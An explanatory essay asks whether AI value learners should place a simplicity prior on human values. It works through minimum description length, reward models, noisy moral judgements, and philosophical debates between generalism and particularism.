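# Should value learners place a simplicity prior on human values?

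## Simplicity priors and how machines learn values

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build machines that infer what people value from data, such as their choices, ratings or stated reasons, and then act on the result. Such a machine, called a value learner, never has enough data to settle every case, so it needs a way to choose between accounts of human values that agree on the data so far but disagree elsewhere. One common way is a simplicity prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more probability before any data arrive.

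People disagree about how strong a simplicity prior should be. Some favour a strong one because they think much of the complication in moral judgements is error. Others deny that morality reduces to principles at all. Still others think that human values have structure but need a very long description, or that a few simple principles cover most cases and a learner can pick up the exceptions from data.

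Suppose a value learner has a thousand human verdicts on broken promises. The rule "breaking a promise is wrong" fits most of them, while a much longer rule with many special clauses fits them all. The learner has to choose between the rules, and its choice determines how it will treat the next broken promise, for which it has no verdict.

### Learning from comparisons and from behaviour

Many current systems learn from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, which is usually far easier than giving each answer a calibrated score. The predominant way of turning such marks into a measure of quality is the Bradley–Terry model, which Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, set out and examine. It assumes that each answer y to a question x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that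 only the gap between two scores matters:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This produces a reward model, which scores how good an output or action is. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. Real comparisons may not fit the formula. If people mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then tends towards the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones, by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Giving every answer a single number is therefore a simplification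 made before anyone adds a simplicity prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are literally scalar.

Behaviour is the other main source of data. Inverse reinforcement learning uses what a person does to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. It assumes that the person acts to collect as much reward as possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust say the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. A model with 360 million parameters learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

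Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward that is equal everywhere makes every course of action equally good, so it fits anything a person might do. To narrow the choice, Ng and Russell looked for rewards under which the person's choices beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and subtracted a penalty for the summed absolute size of the rewards (restated in Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker, 2025, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*). So the field has had a simplicity preference since its first paper. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir gave the problem a Bayesian form, in which prior knowledge and the observed actions together yield a probability distribution over reward functions. Behaviour also reflects people's mistakes, and telling those apart from their values is a separate problem.

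### The two-part code

Weighing simplicity against fit requires a common unit. The minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, measures both in bits. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents its earliest version, the two-part code, which selects the hypothesis H with the smallest

total cost = L(H) + L(D | H)

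Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D once the hypothesis is known. For yes-or-no verdicts, von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe the second part as an instruction: apply the rule to every case, then flip the answers for cases 2, 7 and 14. L(D | H) therefore grows as the rule gets more cases wrong, while L(H) grows as the rule gains clauses.

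Minimising this total amounts to Bayesian inference with a particular prior. An efficient code gives short messages to probable data, so that L(D | H) = −log₂ P(D | H). For the hypotheses, take any code in which no message forms the beginning of another. Its lengths satisfy Kraft's inequality, which says that the quantities 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, and this is what allows them to serve as probabilities, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, explain. With 2^(−L(H)) as the prior, Bayes' rule gives

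P(H | D) ∝ 2^(−L(H)) × P(D | H) = 2^(−[L(H) + L(D | H)])

Under the two-part code, the hypothesis with the shortest total description length has the highest posterior probability, and each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's probability. Grünwald rejects the common claim that minimum description length as a whole is a special case of Bayesian statistics, because its later versions use codes with no Bayesian counterpart.

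### A worked example with 1,000 judgements

The broken-promises example has 1,000 cases, each with a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong". The rule lengths below are invented for illustration, but the number of bits needed to record a rule's misses comes from a formula. If a fraction p of n verdicts departs from the rule, an efficient code needs about n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits to record which ones.

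| Hypothesis | Bits for the rule | Misses | Bits for the misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule; write out every verdict | 0 | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Breaking a promise is wrong" | 20 | 60 | 327 | 347 |
| "Breaking a promise is wrong, unless it saves a life" | 50 | 10 | 81 | 131 |
| The same, with the last ten cases listed one by one | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

The rule with one exception wins. Its extra clause costs 30 bits and saves 246. Writing the last ten cases into the rule costs 150 bits and saves only 81, because a rule has to describe each case in general terms (15 bits apiece here), whereas a list of misses only has to point to places among 1,000 verdicts that are already on file. In Bayesian terms the one-exception rule comes out 2^69 times as probable as the rule with the special cases, and 2^216 times as probable as the bare rule. (A stricter accounting would add a few bits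 for stating the error rate, which does not change the order.)

So a simplicity prior accepts an exception when it shortens the description of the misses by more than it lengthens the rule. In this example, the strength of the prior can be defined as a factor that multiplies L(H) before the description length of the misses is added. A larger factor penalizes complexity more. The one-exception rule has the lowest total for any factor between about 0.54 and 8.2. Below that range the learner writes all ten oddities into its rule, and above it the learner drops the exception for saving a life.

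The amount of data matters as much as the number of bits needed to state the exception. With 100 verdicts and the same proportions of misses, the bare rule has the shorter total, at about 53 bits with 6 misses, compared with about 58 bits and 1 miss for the rule with the exception. Adding the exception shortens the total once there are a little over 120 verdicts. Random error in the verdicts would also change the comparison.

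A learner can instead keep every hypothesis and weight each by its posterior probability. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that the resulting code is never longer, up to a constant, than the best two-part code. At 100 verdicts, such a learner, choosing between these two rules, would still give the one with the life-saving exception a weight of about 2 per cent. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes, which the bit count ignores. It adds the same number of bits for every miss, although 50 of the bare rule's 60 misses are cases in which a life depended on breaking the promise.

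### Penalties on weights

A reward model contains no sentences whose length anyone could count, only numerical weights, often billions of them. The usual stand-in for L(H) is a penalty on the size of those weights. This is a form of regularization, the general name for changes to training that penalize complicated solutions. The L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights, times a constant λ, to the measure of misfit:

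loss = −ln P(D | w) + λ Σ wᵢ²

This is also a prior. Suppose that before training each weight has an independent Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and variance σ². Its density is proportional to e^(−wᵢ²/2σ²), so −ln P(w) equals Σ wᵢ²/(2σ²) plus a constant. Finding the most probable weights given the data means minimising −ln P(D | w) − ln P(w), which is the loss above with λ = 1/(2σ²). A standard deviation of 1 gives λ = 0.5 and one of 0.1 gives λ = 50, so a firmer prior belief that weights lie near zero means a heavier penalty. Ng and Russell's absolute-value penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and tends to set many rewards to exactly zero.

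A network with small weights has not necessarily learned a short moral rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such measures among the common proxies for simplicity, and how good a proxy they are depends on the network. Neural networks also seem to favour simple patterns even without an added penalty. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) devised small languages in which they could measure the complexity of number sequences exactly, and found that the language model GPT-3 was exponentially more likely to produce the simpler ones. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured simpler sequences. Yang, Shi and colleagues say it is debated whether this preference explains why very large networks do well on new cases, and they offer evidence on one side. They found that the extra bits a network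 needs while it is still learning, compared with the finished network, tracked its error on new images with a correlation above 0.9.

### Overfitting, underfitting and the need for some prior

Overfitting means fitting the accidents of the data, which makes predictions for new cases worse. The 200-bit rule for promises matches all 1,000 verdicts, but if the last ten were slips of attention, its ten special clauses will give wrong verdicts in similar new cases. The wrong model can fit better even when both models have the same number of parameters. Grünwald reports an experiment in which psychologists drew samples of four points from Fechner's law, which relates physical intensity to sensation, then fitted both Fechner's law and a rival, Stevens' law, to each sample. Stevens' law has equally many parameters but is more flexible, and it fitted better in 67 per cent of trials.

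Underfitting, the opposite fault, means using a hypothesis too simple to capture real structure. The bare promise rule underfits because it ignores what the life-saving cases have in common. In a starker example from inverse reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues show that once the penalty in Ng and Russell's method passes a critical value, the best solution is a reward of zero everywhere, which describes a person who values nothing. Underfitting is easier to detect than overfitting. An overly simple rule will err about as often on new cases as it did on old ones, so its record is a fair guide to how it will perform, while an overfitted rule looks excellent until someone tests it on new data.

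There is a mathematical reason to trust short rules that fit. At most 2^k rules have a description of k bits or fewer, so a short rule is unlikely to match a thousand verdicts by luck. Goldblum and colleagues use a bound of this kind: with probability 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases is at most the error rate on the n old ones plus

√([L(H) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

At 95 per cent confidence, the ceiling on the error rate for new cases is 15.2 per cent for the bare promise rule, 14.7 for the one-exception rule and 26.6 for the rule with ten special cases. These ceilings are loose, and the first two are nearly equal. Their ranking differs from the table's only in putting the bare rule ahead of the ten-case rule. The guarantee covers new cases only if they come from the same source as the old ones. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that a preference for short rules can lead a learner to a shortcut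 that fails outside the training domain.

A learner with no preference among hypotheses would not learn at all. The "no free lunch" theorems establish this, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain them using a finite set of cases. For the cases a learner has not yet seen, one possible assignment of correct answers matches all its predictions, and the reverse assignment makes them all wrong. Averaged over all assignments with equal weight, every learner gets 50 per cent right, the same as random guessing.

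One way to avoid this conclusion is to reject the assumption that every assignment deserves equal weight. Nearly all of those assignments have no pattern. At most about one string of bits in 500 can be compressed by ten bits or more, whereas Goldblum and colleagues found that real datasets from many fields compress a great deal. They conclude that a flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems. Their evidence comes from data such as images and tables of flight delays, and it applies to moral judgements only if those compress too.

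Using a simplicity prior also doesn't require believing that human values are simple. Grünwald describes the preference for simplicity as a strategy for small samples, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. If the data come from an exponential curve, which no polynomial equals, the method starts with low-degree polynomials and moves to higher ones as data accumulate, getting ever closer to the curve. He also concedes a weakness that matters for values. When none of the available hypotheses describes the source of the data well, both minimum description length and Bayesian inference sometimes do a bad job of finding the best one.

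### Simple in which language?

Every length in the promise example depends on the choice of language. Twenty bits for "breaking a promise is wrong" is plausible only if the language already has short words for promising and for wrongness. If "saves a life" took 300 bits instead of 30, the total for the one-exception rule would be 401 bits, which is longer than the total for the bare rule. And if the last ten cases shared a feature that the language could name in fewer than 81 bits, adding a second exception would shorten the total.

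The most general attempt to remove this dependence is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs an object. A sequence of ten thousand bits that repeats 0001 has a very short program, while a record of ten thousand coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The invariance theorem says that for any two general-purpose languages, an object's two complexities differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. The constant becomes negligible with enough data, but Grünwald points out that for small samples the theorem is of little help, and the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of syntax. A translator from one programming language to another can easily take thousands of bits, and a few hundred decided the comparison in the promises example. No program can compute Kolmogorov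 complexity in general, so practical methods use more limited languages in which shortest descriptions can be found.

Grünwald partly answers the charge of arbitrariness. For a finite number of well-behaved statistical models, later versions of the minimum description length principle fix the code, which gives a measure of complexity that does not depend on how the models are parameterized. An open-ended collection of moral rules does not meet these conditions, so some choice of language remains, and that choice can carry a good deal of moral content. A designer might, for instance, favour hypotheses that resemble known human moral codes, however long they are in an ordinary programming language. By Kraft's inequality, that preference also corresponds to a code, one that gives human-like values short descriptions. A simplicity prior on values therefore specifies very little until someone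 chooses the basic vocabulary.

### What the learner is aiming at

The promise example also left open what a value learner is trying to learn from the verdicts. It may be trying to learn people's actual judgements, meaning what they would say about the next case if asked, inconsistencies included. The ten leftover verdicts are then facts to predict, and a rule that omits them is wrong about ten cases. It may instead be trying to learn what people would endorse on reflection, with more information and time, and after comparing the case with others. Some of the ten might then disappear. For example, someone who excused a friend and condemned a stranger for the same broken promise might withdraw one of those verdicts. Or it may be trying to learn moral truth, meaning what is right whatever anyone thinks, if there is such a thing. The verdicts are then only evidence, and even the 940 that agree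 with the bare rule could be mistaken.

The two-part code doesn't determine which of these aims is right. In Rissanen's philosophy, as Grünwald describes it, noise is whatever the chosen hypothesis leaves unexplained, whether or not it consists of errors. More data also helps with some of these aims more than others. A learner that tracks actual judgements can recover from a wrong prior if it has enough verdicts and a rich enough set of hypotheses. A learner that tracks reflective judgements can do so only if its data also include the results of reflection. If the aim is moral truth, a million more verdicts might repeat the same mistake, and the learner's conclusions would depend much more on its prior.

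Moral philosophers disagree about whether morality is best understood through moral principles. Generalism is the view that it is, and particularism is the family of views that deny this. A generalist may still think the principles are many and long, so generalism alone does not guarantee a short L(H).

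## The case for a strong prior from noisy moral judgements

The main argument for a strong simplicity prior is that if many moral judgements are mistaken, a theory that fits all of them fits the mistakes too. The economist Robin Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, compares moral philosophy to drawing a curve through scattered points. The points are intuitions about what is right in particular cases, and the curve is a set of principles. Usually no curve is both very simple and very close to every point, so the choice of curve depends on how much error one expects beforehand. People who expect small, rare errors and have no prior preference for simplicity will accept nearly every intuition at face value, while those who expect large errors will attribute many of the local variations to noise and settle on simpler principles that depend less on context.

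### The price of an exception

Hanson states this in words, but the two-part code makes it exact. Suppose each verdict departs from the correct rule with probability e, independently of the others. Recording a verdict that the rule gets right takes −log₂(1 − e) bits, and recording one that it gets wrong takes −log₂ e. Changing the rule so that it gets one more verdict right therefore saves

log₂[(1 − e)/e] bits

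In the promise example, the exception for saving a life cost 30 bits. How much evidence it needs depends heavily on e:

| Expected error rate | Bits saved per misfit corrected | Corrected misfits needed to cover 30 bits | Relevant cases needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 10 | 12 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 15 | 25 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 52 | 257 |

The last column is larger because some verdicts will mistakenly go against a correct exception, and each of those cancels a verdict in its favour.

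Raising the expected error rate from 1 to 20 per cent has the same effect on the choice of rule as multiplying L(H) by 3.3. So a learner with an ordinary prior and a realistic error rate already behaves as if it had a strong prior. A designer who also adds a heavier penalty because the data are noisy counts the noise twice.

The verdicts also limit how much random error anyone can claim. The life-saving exception corrects 50 misfits, so a learner would drop it only with an assumed error rate of about 40 per cent. But even without the exception, the rule disagrees with only 6 per cent of the verdicts.

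In his blog post *Minimal Morality*, Hanson argues that moral intuitions seem very noisy, because they change with the wording of a case and vary between people and cultures. With that much noise, he would trust only the simplest consistent pattern in them, which he takes to be that it is usually good for people to get what they want. For example, if you drop a pencil and want it back, you should pick it up. He argues that rules such as "don't lie" add less than they seem to, because people usually defend them by their benefits and suspend them when following them would stop many others from getting what they want. The result is close to preference utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. In his academic paper, Hanson claims more cautiously that expecting more error might, but need not, lead to utilitarianism.

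The caution is warranted because, as e approaches 50 per cent, each verdict's value as evidence falls to zero and the prior alone determines the principle. "Everything is permitted" is shorter than Hanson's rule and also allows people to pick up their pencils. Hanson later reworded the pattern as a claim about which outcomes are better, which "everything is permitted" doesn't imply. But describing the cases in terms of better outcomes is a choice of vocabulary, and at such error rates that choice almost entirely determines the result. One reader of the post also asked whether picking up a pencil is a moral case at all.

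### How often people contradict themselves

Researchers can measure how often a person answers the same moral question differently, but nobody can measure how often those answers miss the moral truth. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They shuffled the order of the patients and of their features to make repeats harder to recognise. In the larger of two experiments, with 82 people, participants departed from their usual choice about 1 per cent of the time on pairs where nearly everyone chose the same patient. On pairs that divided people, they did so 12 to 14 per cent of the time in that experiment, and about 10 to 18 per cent across both experiments.

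A single error rate for all verdicts is therefore a poor assumption. Correcting a misfit saves 6.6 bits at an error rate of 1 per cent but only 2.6 at 14 per cent, so an exception that adds 30 bits would have to correct 12 misfits instead of 5. Exceptions mostly concern cases in which considerations conflict, and these seem to be the cases on which people waver. The evidence for exceptions is thus weaker than a uniform error rate would suggest, which strengthens the argument for simplicity.

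Repeating the question is another remedy for random wavering, though. If a person slips 14 per cent of the time and the slips are independent, the majority of five answers is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. A learner that can repeat its questions therefore has less need of a strong prior.

Not every change of answer is a slip. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who each completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often in harder cases. Some seemed to change at random, while others came to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Their choices alone don't show whether this was fatigue or a considered decision that some features shouldn't count. If it was a considered decision, the later answers are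 better evidence than the earlier ones, and averaging the two would be a mistake.

The ratings used to train chatbots look noisier. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on human ratings or comparisons, then trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs got scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs did. The second figure overstates the noise, because more than half of those comparisons involved requests that differed in harmfulness. In about 17 per cent of the 281 comparisons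 of equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that such answers can reflect genuine preferences, preferences people construct on the spot, measurement faults, or "non-attitudes", where a person has no view but answers anyway. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 PRISM cases in which identical material got clearly different scores, they classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement faults and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. The classification rests on their own reading of each case, and the sample contains only inconsistent ratings, so the proportions don't describe ratings in general. But they do suggest that some of the ratings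 a reward model learns from aren't noisy reports of a value.

### Errors that people share

The formula for exceptions assumes that errors are independent, but the same ratings give some reason to doubt this. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent ones. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests. The link between inconsistency and lower scores may be partly mechanical, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless ratings do tend to be too lenient, collecting more of them will not average the error away.

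A simplicity prior offers little protection against errors of this sort, because a shared bias is usually easy to describe. Suppose most people in a community wrongly think that promises to outsiders don't bind. The clause "unless the promise was to an outsider" might take 30 bits to state. If it accounts for 100 of the verdicts, at an expected error rate of 10 per cent it shortens the encoding of those verdicts by about 317 bits. The learner therefore adopts the prejudice as a principle, and more data from the same community only make it more confident.

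Hanson allows for correlated errors by looking for signs that a whole group of intuitions is suspect. He picks two that philosophers widely accept: the intuition arose from an arbitrary historical accident, or it serves oneself or one's group in a way that people hide from themselves. He argues that intuitions about health care show both signs. On his account, people evolved to care for sick allies largely to show loyalty, under conditions that no longer hold, while believing that they did it only to improve the ally's health. He would therefore fit principles mainly to intuitions from other areas of life and extend those principles to medicine. This amounts to giving intuitions about health care an error rate near 50 per cent and leaving the error rates of the others unchanged. A preference for short principles could not have found this error by itself, so the correction depends on his evolutionary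 account of the intuitions, which is open to dispute.

### Overfitting in moral philosophy

The philosopher Audrey Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, finds the same fault in how philosophers build theories. She argues that much of ethics consists of building models that use the descriptive facts of a case to predict whether an act is right or wrong. Because these models make predictions, they can overfit. Unlike a moral law, a model does not make an act wrong, and it can be useful even if it has exceptions. Bykvist and Roussos (2025), in *A plea for modelling in ethics*, also argue that ethicists already build models and would do it better if they recognised it.

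Powers's main example is Kant on marriage. Kant held that one must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means, a principle that doesn't distinguish between men and women. Yet he also accepted the husband's superiority over his wife. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reasoned, but she describes the resulting model as a general principle with an extra parameter, added to make it agree with what people around him took for granted.

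She lists four faults in such models. Their builders add parts only to fit the data. They can fit almost any data, so a good fit gives little information. They predict badly. For example, the parameter used to excuse unequal marriage also excuses unequal pay and the exclusion of women from public life. And they don't help us tell good data from bad, whereas a more rigid principle would have conflicted with the accepted view of marriage and shown that one of the two had to be rejected.

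Whether Kant's parameter counts as overfitting in the statistical sense depends on what the model is meant to predict. "Husbands are superior to wives" is a short rule that would have matched many eighteenth-century verdicts, including new ones. It was probably a good model of what Kant's neighbours thought, but it fails as a model of what is right. To reject it, a learner would have needed some reason to distrust those verdicts or a firm prior commitment to equality, and a general preference for short rules provides neither.

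Work on the trolley problem is closer to ordinary overfitting. In the original case, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Many people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, and philosophers have repeatedly revised their principles to fit these judgements and the puzzles that followed. In one variant, by Frances Kamm, a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the diverted trolley would stop it by hitting the one person on the side track. Powers counts 25 trolley cases in the index of one of Kamm's books, and with each case theorists can add another clause to fit a single odd verdict.

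In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, Forster and Sober (1994) explain why this should worry anyone who wants accurate predictions. They brought into philosophy a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who worked out how much, on average, the fit of a flexible family of curves to old data exaggerates its accuracy on new data. The estimate of a family's predictive accuracy is the log-likelihood of its best-fitting member minus the number of adjustable parameters. Simplicity then matters because it improves prediction, without any assumption that the world is simple.

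The penalty is light. Each parameter lowers a model's score by one unit of natural log-likelihood, or 1.44 bits, and correcting a single misfit more than makes up for that even at a 20 per cent error rate. The 30-bit penalty on the promise exception also accounts for a search among about a billion possible clauses, which Akaike's correction doesn't cover. Forster and Sober themselves raised a related difficulty. After fitting a flexible family, a researcher can present the best curve as a separate family with no adjustable parameters, which fits just as well and incurs no penalty. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* traces the problem to comparing models that nobody had reason to consider before seeing the data. A principle written to fit the tractor case has the same defect, even if it is short.

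Powers does not recommend a strong prior. She would use simplicity only as a tiebreaker between models that are equal in every other relevant respect, since a more complex model may explain more or cover more cases. The usual scientific check, testing the finished model on data that was held back, is hard to apply in ethics. It isn't clear which judgements to hold back, or whether philosophers have enough good ones to spare, and a prediction about a trolley case can't be checked by observation as a weather forecast can. She suggests choosing cases more carefully and revising models mainly in response to those that a simple recipe generates, such as "harm one to save many". The tractor cases need a longer recipe, so it may be acceptable for a model to get them wrong. She admits that some of the cases this sets aside could matter a great deal for other reasons.

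### One duty or many

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Michael Zhao gives an argument for simplicity that would apply even if moral judgements contained no errors. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because two people working separately would almost never produce the same text. Zhao applies this reasoning to duties. It is wrong to injure people, break promises or fail to return a kindness. A pluralist thinks these are separate duties with nothing deeper in common, while a unitary theory explains them all by one feature, such as causing suffering.

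Suppose ten kinds of act are all wrong. If the duties are separate and nothing else is known, each act could have been wrong or permissible, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and the actual one has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the pluralist hypothesis. If a single feature settles all ten verdicts and there are 20 candidate features, there are at most 20 patterns, and the probability is about 1 in 20. The evidence therefore favours unity by a factor of about 51. Someone who began with even odds should end up 98 per cent confident in unity, and someone who began at 100 to 1 against it should still be about 2 to 1 against. This is the two-part code again, since writing out ten verdicts takes 10 bits and naming one of 20 features takes 4.3.

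Both numbers are open to challenge. The figure of 1,024 assumes that each act was as likely to be permissible as wrong, and few pluralists think that about injuring people. If a pluralist gives each of the ten acts a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, the actual pattern has a probability of 35 per cent, seven times the unitary figure. At 74 per cent, the pattern is equally probable under both hypotheses. Zhao could reply that the pluralist's confidence comes from the judgements that need explaining, which would count the evidence twice. A pluralist who bases it on something else, such as the thought that societies can't survive without these prohibitions, has started to offer a unifying explanation.

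The figure of 20 candidates is easier to challenge. It is fair only if someone could have listed them without looking at the verdicts, but "causes suffering" comes to mind largely because we already know it fits. With 1,024 candidates, the advantage of unity disappears. If the candidates include every feature describable in 30 bits, there are about a billion, and the evidence favours the pluralist by a million to one.

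Zhao also allows for mistaken judgements and for a unitary theory that conflicts with some of them. Ten judgements leave little room for conflict. If the best single feature gets one wrong, and we count only that feature, unity still leads by 2 to 1 at a 10 per cent error rate but trails by about 2 to 1 at 1 per cent. If the feature gets two wrong, unity trails at any error rate. More judgements help a great deal. With 30 judgements, 3 conflicts and a 10 per cent error rate, unity leads by about 3,000 to 1. That assumes the 30 judgements are separate pieces of evidence, so "don't hit people" and "don't kick people" shouldn't count as two.

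### What remains without moral truths

Zhao draws a conclusion that limits the whole argument. Simplicity justifies overriding a judgement only because the simpler theory is more likely to be true, and that requires moral truths for it to match. A reader of *Minimal Morality* made a similar point against Hanson: without an objectively right answer there is nothing for an intuition to be in error about. Zhao considers three ways in which someone who denies moral truths might still defend simplicity, and rejects each:

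- Simple theories are easier to use. But people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, while working out which act maximises happiness can be forbiddingly hard. Convenience also gives no exchange rate between simplicity and fit.
- It is unfair to treat two acts differently because of a distinction that nothing deeper explains. But most people accept some such distinctions even on reflection, such as the one between drowning a person and letting them drown, and every theory has to stop explaining somewhere.
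- Some people just like unified principles. But a personal taste is a poor reason to condemn others who don't share it.

Zhao counts truths that depend on human minds as moral truths, so the argument still applies to a value learner that aims at what people would endorse on reflection, provided there is a fact about what they would endorse. A verdict that someone would withdraw after thinking about it is an error by that standard.

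If the target is people's actual judgements, part of the argument still holds. There are facts about what people will say, and a single psychological cause behind many of their verdicts would produce a regular pattern, just as a single moral principle would. Forster, in *Discussion: Unification and Predictive Accuracy*, argues that the value of unified theories is better understood as predictive accuracy than as Bayesian confirmation, and predictive accuracy doesn't require moral truths. The learner can also hold back 200 of the 1,000 promise verdicts and see which rule predicts them best, a kind of test that Powers found difficult in ethics.

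If a value learner's target is people's own usual answers rather than the moral truth, the relevant error rate is how often people depart from those answers. In the kidney studies, this rate was between about 1 and 20 per cent, which supports a moderate preference for simplicity. Hanson's more radical conclusions require the learner to target the moral truth, which he thinks intuitions often miss.

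W. D. Ross, the British philosopher best known for defending a plurality of duties, would have resisted them even there. Zhao quotes his 1930 remark that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic" or a hastily reached simplicity. The facts he meant were moral convictions. He thought it as self-evident as a mathematical axiom, for example, that keeping a promise counts in an act's favour. He in effect set the formula's error rate, e, close to zero. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, each verdict provides 10 bits of evidence, so three are enough to offset a 30-bit exception. Zhao contrasts him with Michael Huemer, who also relies on intuitions but thinks that many of them could come from parochial bias or the framing of a question, and is therefore willing to revise common morality.

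Ross was certain about which considerations count, which is compatible with a good deal of noise in people's verdicts when those considerations conflict. The kidney studies found roughly that pattern. People hardly ever changed their answers when the choice was easy, and changed them more often when the patients' claims were closely balanced. On that evidence, random noise gives a learner little reason to drop a duty from Ross's list, and more reason to distrust fine-grained rules about how the duties trade off. Someone who wants to shorten the list has to argue that people are consistently wrong about it, and asking them the same question repeatedly can't show whether they are.

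## The case against from moral particularism

On Ross's view, each duty on his list always counts the same way. Keeping a promise, for example, always counts in an act's favour, even when something else outweighs it. Moral particularists deny this. If they are right, there is no small set of fixed considerations and weights for a value learner to find, and a preference for short rules may lead it to learn the wrong values.

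Jonathan Dancy, who has done more than anyone to develop the view, separates a bold version from more cautious ones in *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The bold version is that there are no defensible moral principles. The cautious version is that some principles may be true, but sound moral thinking doesn't depend on having them, and they are at best crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. Only the bold version bears on how strongly a learner should favour short rules, because the cautious version could be true even if a short rule fitted every correct moral verdict.

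### Reasons that depend on context

Dancy's main argument starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count against it, or not count at all, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way.

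Holists have names for the parts of the context that affect whether, and how strongly, a feature counts as a reason. A defeater cancels a reason. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason at all to make it, rather than a weak reason that is outweighed. An enabler allows a feature to count as a reason. The humour is a reason to speak only if the audience will appreciate it. An attenuator weakens a reason, and an intensifier strengthens one, as when the mood is needlessly gloomy and a joke would lift it.

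Some opponents of particularism say that the real reason is the whole combination of features, "funny, inoffensive and likely to amuse these people", and that this combination always counts the same way. Dancy rejects this, and one worry is that reasons made up of so many features would seldom recur. A learner that only has to predict verdicts can ignore the dispute, because both descriptions lead to the same verdict in every case.

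Holism is plausible for weightier matters too. Väyrynen (2023), in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, gives the example of a promise obtained by fraud or under duress, which may give no reason at all to keep it. But holism doesn't rule out principles. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, and Väyrynen in earlier work, pointed out that defeaters and enablers may follow rules. "A remark's being funny counts in favour of making it if the audience will appreciate it and nobody will be offended" is a general principle, yet it makes humour count in some contexts and not in others. Kant arguably held a view like this. On McKeever and Ridge's reading, he thought promoting someone's happiness counts in an act's favour when it is consistent with the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, and otherwise counts for nothing.

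Holism is compatible with both simple and complex values, as measured by the two-part code. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features of the context could affect whether humour counts, which makes about a million possible contexts. If only two features matter, specifying which two, and whether each has to be present or absent, takes about 10 bits. If the answer in each context is unrelated to the others, a table of the answers takes about a million bits. Holism does count against a reward function that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results, since no single weight for humour could be right in every context. But ruling out that kind of simple function still leaves others, such as the 10-bit rule.

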